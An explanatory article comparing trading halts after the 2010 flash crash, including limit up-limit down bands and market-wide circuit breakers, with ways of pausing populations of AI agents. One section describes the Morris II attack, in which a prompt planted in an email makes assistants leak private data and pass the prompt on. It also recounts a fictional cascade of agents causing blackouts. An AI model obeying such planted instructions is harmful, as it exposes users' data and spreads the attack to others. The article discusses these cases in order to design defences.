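# Trading halts after flash crashes as a precedent for pausing AI agents

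## What is a trading halt, and why compare markets with populations of AI agents?

A trading halt is a period in which an exchange executes no trades. It can cover one security, one venue or a whole market. Exchanges halt trading for reasons such as pending company news and technical faults, but some halts start automatically because prices have moved too far or too fast. The rule behind an automatic halt is called a circuit breaker. It stops trading when a measured quantity, usually a price, crosses a threshold set in advance. The *Futures Glossary* published by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, traces the term to a presidential task force that recommended circuit breakers in January 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The glossary gives their purpose as "a cooling-off period" during large declines within a day.

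American exchanges and regulators overhauled these rules after the flash crash in US share prices on May 6, 2010. A flash crash is a very fast, very deep fall in prices that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. Computer programs did much of the trading that day. AI agents, a newer kind of program, now trade too, along with many other tasks. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites more than 150,000 agent-run trading accounts at the retail broker Robinhood by September 2026, and a public warning from the Bank of England that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. If agents can set off a failure that spreads at machine speed, in markets or elsewhere, we should ask whether a halt could stop it.

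### How a price falls without news

An order book is the list of standing offers to buy and sell a security, with the price and quantity of each. Here is an invented one for a share that trades at about $10.

| Shares that buyers want | Price | Shares on offer |
|---|---|---|
| | $10.03 | 400 |
| | $10.01 | 200 |
| 100 | $9.99 | |
| 300 | $9.98 | |
| 500 | $9.90 | |
| 1,000 | $9.00 | |

An investor who sells 100 shares immediately, at whatever price buyers are offering, gets $9.99 a share. Selling 900 shares this way uses up the three best buy orders, and the last 500 shares sell for only $9.90 each. The price has dropped by about one percent even though nothing about the company has changed.

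Now suppose that all three of those buy orders, and the offer at $10.01, came from one market maker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US share markets, and its *Market Maker* defines the term as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a particular stock continuously at a publicly quoted price. The firm earns the difference between its two prices (here it buys at $9.99 and sells at $10.01) and bears the risk that the price moves while it holds the shares. The SEC puts the general minimum it must quote at 100 shares, so a nervous market maker can cut its buy orders to 100 shares at $9.99 and still meet its duty. If someone then makes the same sale of 900 shares, the first 100 sell at $9.99 and the rest go to the bargain hunter at $9.00, so the price now falls ten percent.

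The two cases differ in liquidity, the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Liquidity lasts only while other traders are willing to take the other side of a trade, and a program can withdraw its orders in milliseconds. A halt when there are few orders on the book could help by giving buyers who think $9.00 is absurdly cheap time to enter orders before the next sale, though they may not do so.

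A price fall in one market can spread to others. Imagine an index that adds up the prices of two shares, one at $10 and one at $20, so that it stands at 30. A futures contract on the index is an agreement today on a price for the index at a later date. Ignoring interest and dividends, that price should be about $30. *ETF Basics and Structure*, from the US fund industry's association, ICI, explains that an exchange-traded fund pools investments and has its own shares, which trade on stock exchanges during the day. If each fund share represents one share of each stock, it should also cost about $30.

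Arbitrage keeps the three prices together. Say a large seller pushes the futures contract down to $29.40. A trader can buy the contract at $29.40, sell fund shares at $30, and keep the difference once the prices meet again. The purchases raise the futures price, but the sales push the fund's price down, perhaps to $29.70. An SEC *Investor Bulletin* on these funds describes how a large institution with a special arrangement with the fund can then buy a large block of fund shares and exchange it with the fund for the underlying securities. The institution can sell those securities at their old, higher price, which pushes that price down too. Selling that began in futures has now lowered the share prices of two companies whose shares nobody had set out to sell. The trading that normally keeps prices aligned can therefore spread a crash between markets, at least until arbitrageurs become too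 afraid to trade and the prices diverge.

### A halt, a band, a kill switch and a slowdown

Suppose the 900-share sale comes from a broken program that will keep selling all afternoon. There are four ways to intervene, with quite different effects.

A halt stops everyone from trading, whether their programs are broken or sound, though in many halts traders can still enter and cancel orders. A reopening auction can then collect the waiting orders and restart trading at a single price. The broadest American halt is the market-wide circuit breaker. At its mildest level, according to the SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, trading stops across the market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 percent from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m.

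A price band, by contrast, leaves the market open but blocks trades beyond certain prices. With a floor at $9.50, the broken program could keep selling at $9.90 as long as there were buyers, but nobody could sell at $9.00. The American rule for single shares, limit up-limit down, combines a band with a halt. Each share trades inside a moving band, and trading in that share pauses if its price gets stuck at the edge. People often, and reasonably, call the whole arrangement a circuit breaker, though the band takes effect before any trading stops.

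A kill switch removes one participant from the market. The broker or the exchange cancels the broken program's orders and refuses new ones, while everyone else can keep trading. Wang and Saxena point out that algorithmic trading firms in the European Union must already have a kill switch that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

The remaining option is to slow trading down. An exchange can hold each incoming order for a short, fixed time before it reaches the order book. It can also replace continuous trading with call auctions, which the CFTC describes as traders placing orders over a set period and the exchange matching them afterwards. The broken program keeps selling under either rule, but others have more time to notice and respond.

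The information each control requires matters as much as its effect. A kill switch is the most precise of the four, but it is useless until somebody knows which participant to switch off. A halt requires only that a price cross a set limit. Because nobody has to identify a culprit first, a halt can start quickly, but it also stops many traders who have done nothing wrong.

"Circuit breaker" also has two meanings in computing that don't apply here. It can refer to a software pattern in which a program stops calling a service that keeps failing, or to a training method that interrupts a language model's internal processing when it heads towards harmful output.

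### AI agents, and two ways for harm to spread among them

An AI agent is a language-model system that takes actions through tools, messages or orders without a person approving each step. Someone gives it a goal, such as keeping a savings account invested within certain limits. The model reads the news and the account balance, decides on a step, places an order through a broker's software, reads the result and decides again. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers a question and waits.

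Automated trading is much older than AI agents built on language models. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva explain that earlier autonomous systems followed a known set of rules, so their behaviour was relatively predictable. An agent built on a language model can pursue looser goals over longer periods, and the same input does not always lead to the same output. An engineer can read the code of a 2010 trading algorithm to work out what it will do when the price falls two percent, but has to run a language model many times and count how often it gives each response.

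Wang and Saxena distinguish two ways harm can pass from one agent to the next. One is infection, in which an agent that has come to follow an attacker's instructions causes other agents to follow them too. This is possible because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text, so a sentence planted in the material can act as an instruction. Their example is Morris II, an experimental attack on email assistants. The attacker plants a prompt in an email. An assistant that retrieves the email follows the prompt, leaks private data and forwards the prompt to the next assistant, which does the same. The name refers to the Morris worm, which spread across the early Internet within hours in 1988. Engineers could fix the bugs that worm exploited. Morris II instead exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions, which is what makes agents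 useful, and Wang and Saxena conclude that no patch removes this weakness.

The other way is propagation without compromise, in which sound agents amplify a harm by reacting correctly to a corrupted price, message or record. In the order book example, suppose an attacker takes over one trading agent and makes it sell 900 shares, and the price drops to $9.90. A second agent, whose owner told it to sell after a one percent fall, also sells, and a third agent then finds the price lower still. No attacker has touched the second or third agent, and a security team that searched their memory for malicious text would find none. Futures traders have long known a rule-bound version of this, which the CFTC lists as cascading stop orders. These are orders to sell once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

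This distinction determines which controls can work. A kill switch is a sensible response to infection because it can isolate compromised agents once they are found. It does little when harm spreads without compromise, because there is no agent to isolate beyond the first. Wang and Saxena argue that only controls on the channel, such as circuit breakers on prices or checks on where a record came from, can stop this kind of harm. A halt is such a control, and in principle it also interrupts infection, since an agent that cannot send messages cannot pass on a prompt.

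Markets and populations of AI agents are less alike after the halt. A pause can correct a false price, because buyers return and the price recovers. But an infected agent is still infected when the pause ends, so the spread resumes unless defenders have used the time to find and clean it.

### What the comparison claims

The comparison between markets and populations of AI agents is narrow. In both, automated participants react to one another faster than people can step in, and a pause gives people time to do so.

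The market side of this comparison rests largely on the flash crash of 2010. According to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds during the worst of the crash. Trading then paused for five seconds, and CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders supply the liquidity that turned prices around. CME Group is not a neutral judge of its own safeguard, but this episode is why people look to markets for a precedent.

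Others have already applied the idea to agents. The SIPRI essay cites the 2010 crash as an example of how automated systems can do great damage by interacting, even without an attacker. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* opens with a fictional disaster set in 2028. A big internet provider fails, and its customers' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud firms mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock customers out. Companies fall back on their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. The story is fiction and proves nothing, but it illustrates how harm could spread outside a stock market while every agent does its job and none is compromised. The authorities in the story can temporarily shut the markets, but recovery everywhere else depends on a "herculean effort"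 by IT teams.

A population of AI agents can act faster than people can step in, even when each agent is slow. Wang and Saxena measured TradingAgents, a published design in which several language-model roles confer before a trade, at over 240 seconds per decision, while high-frequency strategies need reaction times below a tenth of a millisecond. A person could easily overrule one agent that takes four minutes to decide. But if hundreds of agents read the same headline and decide within the same four minutes, no supervisor can review all their decisions in time. Simpler agents can also exchange messages much faster than this, so the population's speed will vary a good deal from one kind of agent to another.

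Even where the speeds are comparable, markets have three advantages that populations of agents may lack:

1. A market has a public price. Everyone can see that the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent, and nobody has to interpret it. Agents that write code, answer email and book freight produce no single number of this kind, and an infected assistant may look perfectly normal from outside while it forwards the attacker's prompt.

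2. Share trading runs through venues that can stop it. The United States has many exchanges, but the SEC describes procedures that coordinate their halts across share and futures markets. Agents reach one another through email, shared files, websites and the software of many companies in many countries. The coverage of a halt, meaning the share of interactions that it actually stops, could therefore be far lower for agents than for shares.

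3. Few traders want a halt to fail. Some would like to sell before it begins, and some lose money because of it, but they have little to gain from sabotaging the mechanism. An attacker who has spent effort on compromising agents has every reason to do so, and will look for whichever channel the halt has left open.

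## What happened in the Flash Crash of 2010, and what ended it?

On May 6, 2010, futures on the S&P 500 fell more than 5 percent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, trading in a single futures contract stopped for five seconds, and people cite this pause as a precedent. Futures prices began to rise soon after trading resumed, but many individual shares and funds kept falling, a few of them to a cent, on exchanges that had not paused. The standard account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The staffs of the two regulators wrote it, and the commissions expressed no view on its findings.

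### A large sale in a nervous market

Share prices were already falling that day. Investors were worried about European government debt, the cost of insuring against a Greek default had risen, and the euro began to drop sharply at about 1 p.m. By 2:30 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down about 2.5 percent.

The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, worth about $50,000 at the time, that trades only on CME's electronic platform. SPY is an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index. Buy orders for both had dwindled since the morning, much more for the E-mini than for SPY.

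| Time | Orders to buy the E-mini | Orders to buy SPY |
|---|---|---|
| Early morning | nearly $6 billion | about $275 million |
| 2:30 p.m. | $2.65 billion | $220 million |
| Just before the pause | about $58 million | about a quarter of the morning's level |

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The staffs did not name the company, but Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the summary of their report, quotes a *New York Times* article identifying it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm. According to the article, Barclays Capital supplied the selling algorithm, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings.

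The algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the contracts the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. When the company had sold on this scale before, it had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, while the whole sale took 20 minutes this time.

A busy market can usually absorb more selling, but high volume doesn't guarantee this, because volume also counts trades between people who don't want to keep what they buy. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the algorithm, which sells in proportion to volume, sells 900 in the next. If the buyers resell them within seconds, and the next buyers do the same, volume rises although nobody has agreed to hold the contracts, and the algorithm sells more in response.

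On May 6, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and try to hold little, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 E-minis to reduce it, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all, a third of the market's volume. The price fell about 3 percent in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs who bought the cheap futures sold SPY or individual shares at the same time, and SPY fell about 3 percent too.

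In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The staffs call this a "hot-potato" effect. Under the algorithm's rule, that volume alone would have added about 2,400 contracts to its selling target for the next minute. The E-mini fell another 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds to 1056, its low for the day.

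By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left. Waddell & Reed's algorithm had sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute since 2:32, so at that pace it alone could have used up the remaining orders in less than half a minute.

### How the exchange's software decided to pause

CME had a safeguard called Stop Logic against the cascading stop orders described in the previous section. According to *The Flash Crash*, a study of E-mini trading by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the software checked whether executing the waiting stop orders would move the price outside a fixed range. For the E-mini, the range was six index points in either direction, or about 0.6 percent at the day's low.

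In an invented example of the calculation, the last trade was at 1056, and the remaining buy orders are at 1055, 1052 and 1048, with only a few contracts at each price. Investors have left stop orders to sell if the price falls to 1055, 1053 or 1050. A small sale at 1055 triggers the first stop order, which uses up the buyers at 1055 and trades at 1052. That triggers the second, and the chain ends at 1048, eight points below the last trade before it began. The software pauses trading instead of executing the chain.

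Stop Logic therefore responded to a shortage of buy orders, and even a 10 percent fall might never have triggered it if the decline had been slow. The E-mini had already lost more than 5 percent without a pause, presumably because there had been just enough buyers at each step to keep the next price jump within six points.

During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. It then ran the same auction that opens trading each day and returned to continuous trading at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and began to rise. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), a separate study with the same main title, the E-mini was back at its pre-crash level by 2:55. The regulators' staffs put the near-complete recovery at 3:08.

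Waddell & Reed kept selling as the price rose, so the big seller's exit did not cause the rebound. Its algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, more than twice as fast as before.

### Why shares went on falling

CME's pause stopped all trading in the E-mini because the contract trades only on CME, but it did not apply to the nearly 8,000 shares and exchange-traded funds that traded elsewhere that day.

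Many of the firms that normally offered to buy those shares had their own safeguards, which automatically stopped their trading systems when prices moved past preset limits so that people could check what was going on. At about 2:45 many of these systems stopped at once. Staff at each firm then had to work out whether the price data was wrong, how much the firm had lost, and whether its computers could handle the number of orders. Several firms told the regulators that they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, because so many kinds of securities were falling together.

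They also worried that exchanges would cancel trades afterwards. A firm might buy a share for $20 that cost $40 a few minutes earlier, and sell futures to protect itself against a further fall. If the exchange later cancels the purchase as an obvious error, the firm still has the futures sale, which loses money as the market recovers, with no gain on the share to offset the loss. So a cautious firm might reasonably decline to buy at all.

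Some firms came back with worse prices or smaller orders, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only a few shares at a time as volume rose nearly tenfold.

CME's pause in E-mini futures trading made sellers wait along with everyone else, but when a market maker paused its own system, its buy orders disappeared while sellers kept selling.

More sell orders were also arriving. That afternoon, many brokerage intermediaries that usually fill small investors' orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead. Falling prices also set off investors' stop-loss orders. Many of the orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

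For some shares, the only prices left were stub quotes. These were absurd prices, such as a cent to buy and $100,000 to sell, that market makers could post to meet their duty to quote when they did not want to trade. Nobody expected these orders to trade, but once the other orders were gone, the exchanges' computers matched market orders against them.

Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, according to an account that Aldrich and colleagues quote. Accounts of this fall, the best-known example, differ. The magazine Nautilus gives a starting price of roughly $30 and says the fall took seven seconds. Procter & Gamble, a far larger company, dropped from around $60 to $39. Apple fell by a fifth and also traded briefly at nearly $100,000 a share.

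About 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98 percent of them at prices within 10 percent of their 2:40 level. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60 percent away from that level. Many of these trades came from small investors. By about 3:00 buyers had returned and most prices were normal again, and the main indices closed about 3 percent down on the day.

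After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade at least 60 percent away from its 2:40 price. For a share priced at $40 at 2:40, the cut-off was $16, so an investor whose stop-loss order had sold it for $15 got it back, while one whose order had sold it for $17 did not. Firms that had bought at the most extreme prices lost their bargains, as the cautious ones had feared.

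### The New York Stock Exchange's slow mode

The New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a single stock through what it called liquidity replenishment points. If a stock's price moved too far too quickly, the exchange switched that stock from automatic execution to a slower, partly manual process, which gave people on the trading floor time to find someone to take the other side of the orders. The number of these slowdowns rose well above normal from about 1 p.m. on May 6.

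The slow mode applied only on that exchange. Other venues kept trading the same share at full speed, and American rules let them trade at a worse price than New York's if New York's price was not available automatically.

The New York exchange defended its slow mode as protection against the kind of trade that others later had to cancel. An order waiting for a floor auction could not execute at a stub quote just because the order book had emptied. Rival exchanges objected that slow mode took buyers out of reach when sellers needed them most. Suppose investors want to buy 5,000 shares of a company at reasonable prices, and the orders for 3,000 of those shares are in New York. When New York slows down, a seller in a hurry goes elsewhere, finds buyers for only 2,000 shares, and pushes the price down much further.

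Regulators took the objection seriously. In preliminary findings in May 2010, they raised the possibility that differing trading conventions had worsened the shortage of buyers, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The slow mode does not seem to have been enough to cause the crash by itself, because the slowdowns had become frequent more than an hour and a half earlier.

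Comparing shares that entered slow mode with shares that did not would not settle the matter either, because slow mode began in the shares already moving fastest, which would probably have done worse anyway. The same exchange also had a separate fault. ForexLive (2010) reports that, for more than five minutes from 2:44, the exchange's published quotes in 1,665 securities arrived late by 5 to 20 seconds or more. Traders may have avoided New York because they distrusted its prices, whether or not a share was in slow mode.

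Both sides of the dispute could be right. A seller whose order waited in New York avoided a terrible price, but the delay there may have led to a worse price for a seller whose order went elsewhere. Slowing trading on one exchange can protect its users at the expense of people trading the same share elsewhere.

### What caused the crash?

The regulators' staffs blamed the combination of a nervous market with few buy orders and a very large sale by an algorithm that ignored price. Their best evidence is a count of buyers and sellers in the futures market between 2:32 and 2:45. Excluding intermediaries, who pass contracts on, sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net and buyers bought about 50,000 net. Waddell & Reed's algorithm sold about 35,000, so subtracting its sales eliminates the gap of 30,000. But other sellers accounted for the remaining 45,000 contracts sold.

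The day after the report appeared, CME Group objected that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 percent of E-mini volume on the day of the crash, and that the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. These percentages can understate the seller's effect, because a contract that fast traders pass around ten times counts ten times in the volume. A share below 5 percent is also consistent with the seller's algorithm, which aimed for 9 percent of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, that target would equal only 4.5 percent of the current minute's volume.

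CME's better argument, made in defense of a customer, is that more than half of the sale took place while prices were rising. If the algorithm could sell 40,000 contracts in about six minutes of recovery, then selling 35,000 in 13 minutes can't have been enough to cause a crash by itself. The crash also required a market with hardly any buyers. That fits the staffs' account, but it means market conditions explain much of what had been attributed to the sale.

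Nanex, a company that sells market data, went further and argued that Waddell & Reed never submitted orders that could trade immediately. An order that waits for a buyer is less likely to push the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work that contradicts Nanex's claim, by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had data from Waddell & Reed itself and found that half of the sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

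Others blamed high-frequency traders. To see what these firms did, Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that link every E-mini trade to an account. They looked for accounts that traded on the three days before the crash without building up large holdings, and split these intermediaries into very active High Frequency Traders and less active Market Makers. They kept the same labels for May 6 so that a firm that behaved differently in the crash would stay in its group.

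High Frequency Traders kept the same trading pattern when prices collapsed, while Market Makers changed theirs. On ordinary days, High Frequency Traders tended to buy just as prices rose, and they often took the last available orders at one price before the market moved to the next. In a falling market, the same pattern means selling to the last few buyers. Their programs could therefore make the crash worse without malfunctioning, an example of what the previous section called propagation without compromise.

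The intermediaries' combined net position never exceeded about 6,000 contracts, while the sale was for 75,000. Even calm, well-meaning intermediaries could not have absorbed the sale without trading very differently from usual. They also had no duty to try, because the E-mini had no market makers with formal obligations.

The researchers blamed the fast traders less in later versions of their study. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded in an early draft that these firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse. By May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the firms contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The abstract of the final article reports only that the firms' trading pattern did not change during the crash. The staffs based part of the official account on the study's first version, and some of the researchers had worked for the CFTC, so the study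 is not an independent check on that account.

Menkveld and Yueshen emphasize arbitrage. If arbitrageurs stop trading, a seller on one market can no longer draw on buyers elsewhere and has only the few buyers on that market. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they write that share prices no longer matched across venues just before the crash, and that the shares where arbitrage broke down first were also the first to crash.

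Their theory predicts that order of events, although arbitrageurs may also have left because they foresaw the danger in those shares. Their paper, *The Flash Crash*, claims only "suggestive evidence". The theory still helps explain why a $4.1 billion sale could matter in a market where several million E-mini contracts traded each day.

In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. They alleged that he placed large sell orders in the E-mini at prices somewhat above the market, where they were unlikely to trade. Other traders could see the orders, conclude that many people wanted to sell, and lower their own prices.

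Aldrich and colleagues tested whether Sarao's orders caused the crash, using every change to the E-mini's visible order book, recorded to the millisecond. Sell orders far from the current price did pile up in the hour before the crash, as the charges would suggest. But the researchers found that such distant orders usually had little or no relationship to later prices, and the few statistically significant effects were tiny. They concluded that Sarao's orders probably did not cause the crash, that he could not have foreseen it, and that the staffs' explanation was consistent with the data.

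They could not rule Sarao out entirely, because some trading programs may have left the market in response to distant orders, and nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not show that the spoofing caused the crash.

The same researchers compared May 6 with August 9, 2011, another tense day and the one with the most messages in CME's history. Mid-afternoon prices followed a similar path on both days, except for the sudden plunge and rebound in 2010, so heavy message traffic alone does not explain a flash crash. In their simulation, the chance of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower investors who trade for other reasons, and the market becomes fragile once the slower investors leave.

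Most of these accounts are compatible. A very large sale reached a market with few buyers, fast traders passed the contracts on, and arbitrage first spread the fall and then broke down. The account that blames Sarao is the weakest, since it depends on an effect that hardly appears in the order book data.

### Did five seconds end the crash?

The E-mini fell until the second the pause began and recovered almost as soon as it ended. The pause could plausibly have helped by stopping fast traders from passing contracts to one another and by letting anyone who thought the futures were cheap enter a buy order without the price dropping further in the meantime. The auction then matched all these orders at one price. The regulators' staffs found that selling pressure eased somewhat and buying interest increased during the five seconds.

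But Stop Logic paused trading because buy orders were so scarce that the next few sales would have caused a sharp drop in the price. Buy orders would probably have become more plentiful soon even without a pause, because the E-mini had fallen more than 5 percent in a few minutes and no news had appeared to justify the fall. Without the pause, though, the price might have fallen much further before those buyers arrived.

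Aldrich and colleagues found that, as the crash began, reports of some SPY trades reached the public record later and later, so old prices appeared among current ones. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required a label marking these trades as late. The labels appeared shortly after CME's pause, and the recovery began right away. Programs that had withdrawn because the data made no sense may have returned once they could tell old prices from new ones.

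The researchers call this idea "preliminary and tenuous", and the late reports may have been only a symptom of very fast trading. They also allow that the pause may have been necessary for the data to catch up, in which case it would have helped but not been enough. The delayed New York quotes and the automatic shutdowns at trading firms happened within the same couple of minutes, which makes the effect of the five-second pause even harder to isolate.

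Nobody can know what would have happened that afternoon without the pause. Even knowing that would not separate the effect of the five-second pause from that of the auction that followed, because the two came together. Five seconds is too short for a risk manager to investigate anything, so if the pause helped, it did so by changing what programs did and by letting through orders from people who already wanted to buy. The regulators' interviews suggest that people at the share-trading firms needed several minutes to check their data and decide whether to return.

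The way Stop Logic worked shows that it kept a chain of waiting stop orders from trading at once, at prices more than six points lower. CME Group makes the stronger claim that the pause led to a rally that "restored equilibrium in the equity markets that day", but Accenture traded at one cent at 2:49, more than three minutes after the futures had reopened.

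## Which halts were built afterwards, and how does each one work?

The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker on May 6, 2010, but that afternoon's fall did not trigger it. Over the next two years, regulators approved a trading pause for individual stocks, replaced it with moving price bands, and lowered the market-wide thresholds. Futures exchanges have their own price limits, and another set of price bands covers the overnight trading that American exchanges planned to start in December 2026.

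### The halts that followed the crash of 1987

The market-wide rules date from 1988. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the current version permanent, gives their history.

| Approved | Falls that stop trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | 1 hour, 2 hours |
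| 1996 | The same points (by then 4.5% and 7%) | 30 minutes, 60 minutes |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 30 minutes, 60 minutes |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | From 30 minutes to the rest of the day, depending on the time |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, the rest of the day |

The first thresholds were set in points, so they shrank in percentage terms as share prices rose. Regulators raised them early in 1997, but not by enough. On October 27, 1997, the Dow fell 350 points, about 4.5 percent, and trading stopped under these rules for the first time. When trading resumed half an hour later, the index fell further and reached the second threshold at about 7 percent. The industry concluded that declines of this size did not justify stopping the market, and the 1998 rules set the thresholds in percentages.

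That version was still in force in May 2010, when the market fell 9 percent. The first threshold was 10 percent, but it didn't apply at or after 2:30 p.m., and prices collapsed at about 2:45. By then only a 20 percent fall would have stopped trading.

A market-wide threshold also does little to protect a single stock, because one company's shares can drop to a cent without moving the index much. On May 6, most stocks did not fall far enough to justify closing the whole market.

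### Pauses for single shares

On June 10, 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes. The pause was meant to give new buyers and sellers time to arrive and agree on a reasonable price. In September the SEC (2010) extended the rule to the Russell 1000, a longer list of large companies, and to a set of exchange-traded products.

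The pause applied to all markets at once. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, said the rules would "ensure that all markets pause simultaneously", according to HousingWire. On May 6, the New York Stock Exchange's slow mode had applied only to its own trading, and sellers went to other exchanges.

However, the new rule measured price moves, so it could pause trading only after somebody had traded at the new price. Suppose a $40 share has run out of ordinary buyers, and an investor's market order to sell trades against a stub quote of one cent. That trade moves the price by far more than 10 percent and triggers the pause, but the investor has already sold for a cent.

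### Limit up-limit down, step by step

Limit up-limit down (LULD) prevents that trade. The exchanges and FINRA filed the plan in April 2011, and the SEC approved it as a pilot on May 31, 2012, and permanently in April 2019. The single-share pauses ended as LULD took effect, according to Cboe, an exchange operator.

The rule is an algorithm. The LULD Plan website lists its steps, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) reproduces the plan's text, which describes them in more detail.

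1. A central data processor, which already collects trades from every exchange, averages the prices of a share's trades over the last five minutes. This average is the reference price. The processor replaces it only when the average has moved by at least 1 percent, and keeps each reference price for at least 30 seconds.
2. The processor adds and subtracts a fixed percentage to get a ceiling and a floor, and publishes both.
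3. Every trading venue must prevent trades outside the band.
4. If the cheapest offer to sell drops to the floor, or the best offer to buy rises to the ceiling, the share enters a limit state. Trades at that price can still happen. If traders fill or cancel all the orders that caused the limit state within 15 seconds, trading continues as usual.
5. If some of those orders are still waiting after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on all venues. It can extend the pause by another five minutes.
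6. The listing exchange normally reopens the share with an auction, and the auction price becomes the new reference price.

The width of the band depends on the share's tier and its previous closing price. Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, plus heavily traded exchange-traded products. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
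|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

The bands double for the last 25 minutes of the trading day, except for Tier 2 shares priced above $3. If a share is still paused during the last ten minutes, the listing exchange goes straight to its closing procedure instead of reopening trading in the share.

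A Tier 1 share with a reference price of $40 therefore has a floor of $38, and a market order can't trade against a stub quote at one cent. But the band doesn't produce a buyer, so the seller has to wait at $38 until one turns up or the pause begins.

The 15-second wait filters out brief shortages of buyers or sellers. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states that year but only 10,763 pauses, about one for every nine limit states. That is still about 43 pauses on an average trading day, so a pause in one share is routine.

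The plan pairs bands with pauses because prices can move sharply for two kinds of reason. The pauses accommodate more fundamental price moves, as opposed to erroneous trades or momentary gaps in liquidity (Federal Register, 2013). If someone types the wrong price, the band blocks that trade and trading continues. If a company loses a big lawsuit and its shares are now worth 30 percent less, a band alone would block trades at the new value. The pause and auction let the price move to a new level, and the band then forms around it.

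If a technical fault stops the listing exchange from running the reopening auction, the next reference price is the edge of the band where the share got stuck, and the processor triples the width of the band for the first 30 seconds. Markets Media describes a later change, Amendment 12, that made reopening more uniform across listing exchanges, which should reduce repeat pauses in the same share.

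### A fast fall and a slow one

For example, a share with a 5 percent band might have traded at $100 for the past five minutes, with its trades evenly spaced. For simplicity, this example has the processor update the reference price continuously.

The share starts to fall by $3 a minute. After two minutes it trades at $94. The five-minute average still includes three minutes at $100, and the other two minutes average $97, so the reference price is $98.80 and the floor is $93.86. The share reaches the floor about five seconds later. If sellers are still waiting there after another 15 seconds, trading pauses.

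Now suppose the share falls by only $1 a minute. After ten minutes it trades at $90, a loss of 10 percent. Over the last five minutes it fell from $95 to $90, so the reference price is $92.50 and the floor is about $87.90. The share is still more than $2 above its floor, so trading continues.

Trading pauses only in the first share, even though the second has lost more. In a steady fall, the five-minute average is above the current price by the amount the share loses in two and a half minutes. To reach a 5 percent band, the share has to fall by about 2.1 percent of its current price each minute. At $1 a minute, the second share wouldn't reach its floor until its price was $47.50, after more than 50 minutes.

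The real updating rules change the timing a little. In the fast fall, the average would not yet have moved by 1 percent when the share reached $95, so the floor would still be $95 and the limit state would begin after one minute and 40 seconds. In the slow fall, the share would still drop from $100 to $90 without a pause.

LULD therefore detects how fast a price moves rather than how far it moves in total. That makes sense for a rule aimed at flash crashes, since buyers have time to respond to a slow fall without a halt. But any alarm that measures change over a short window, including one on the number of messages that AI agents send, would miss a harm that grew slowly enough, however large it became.

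### Seven, 13 and 20 percent

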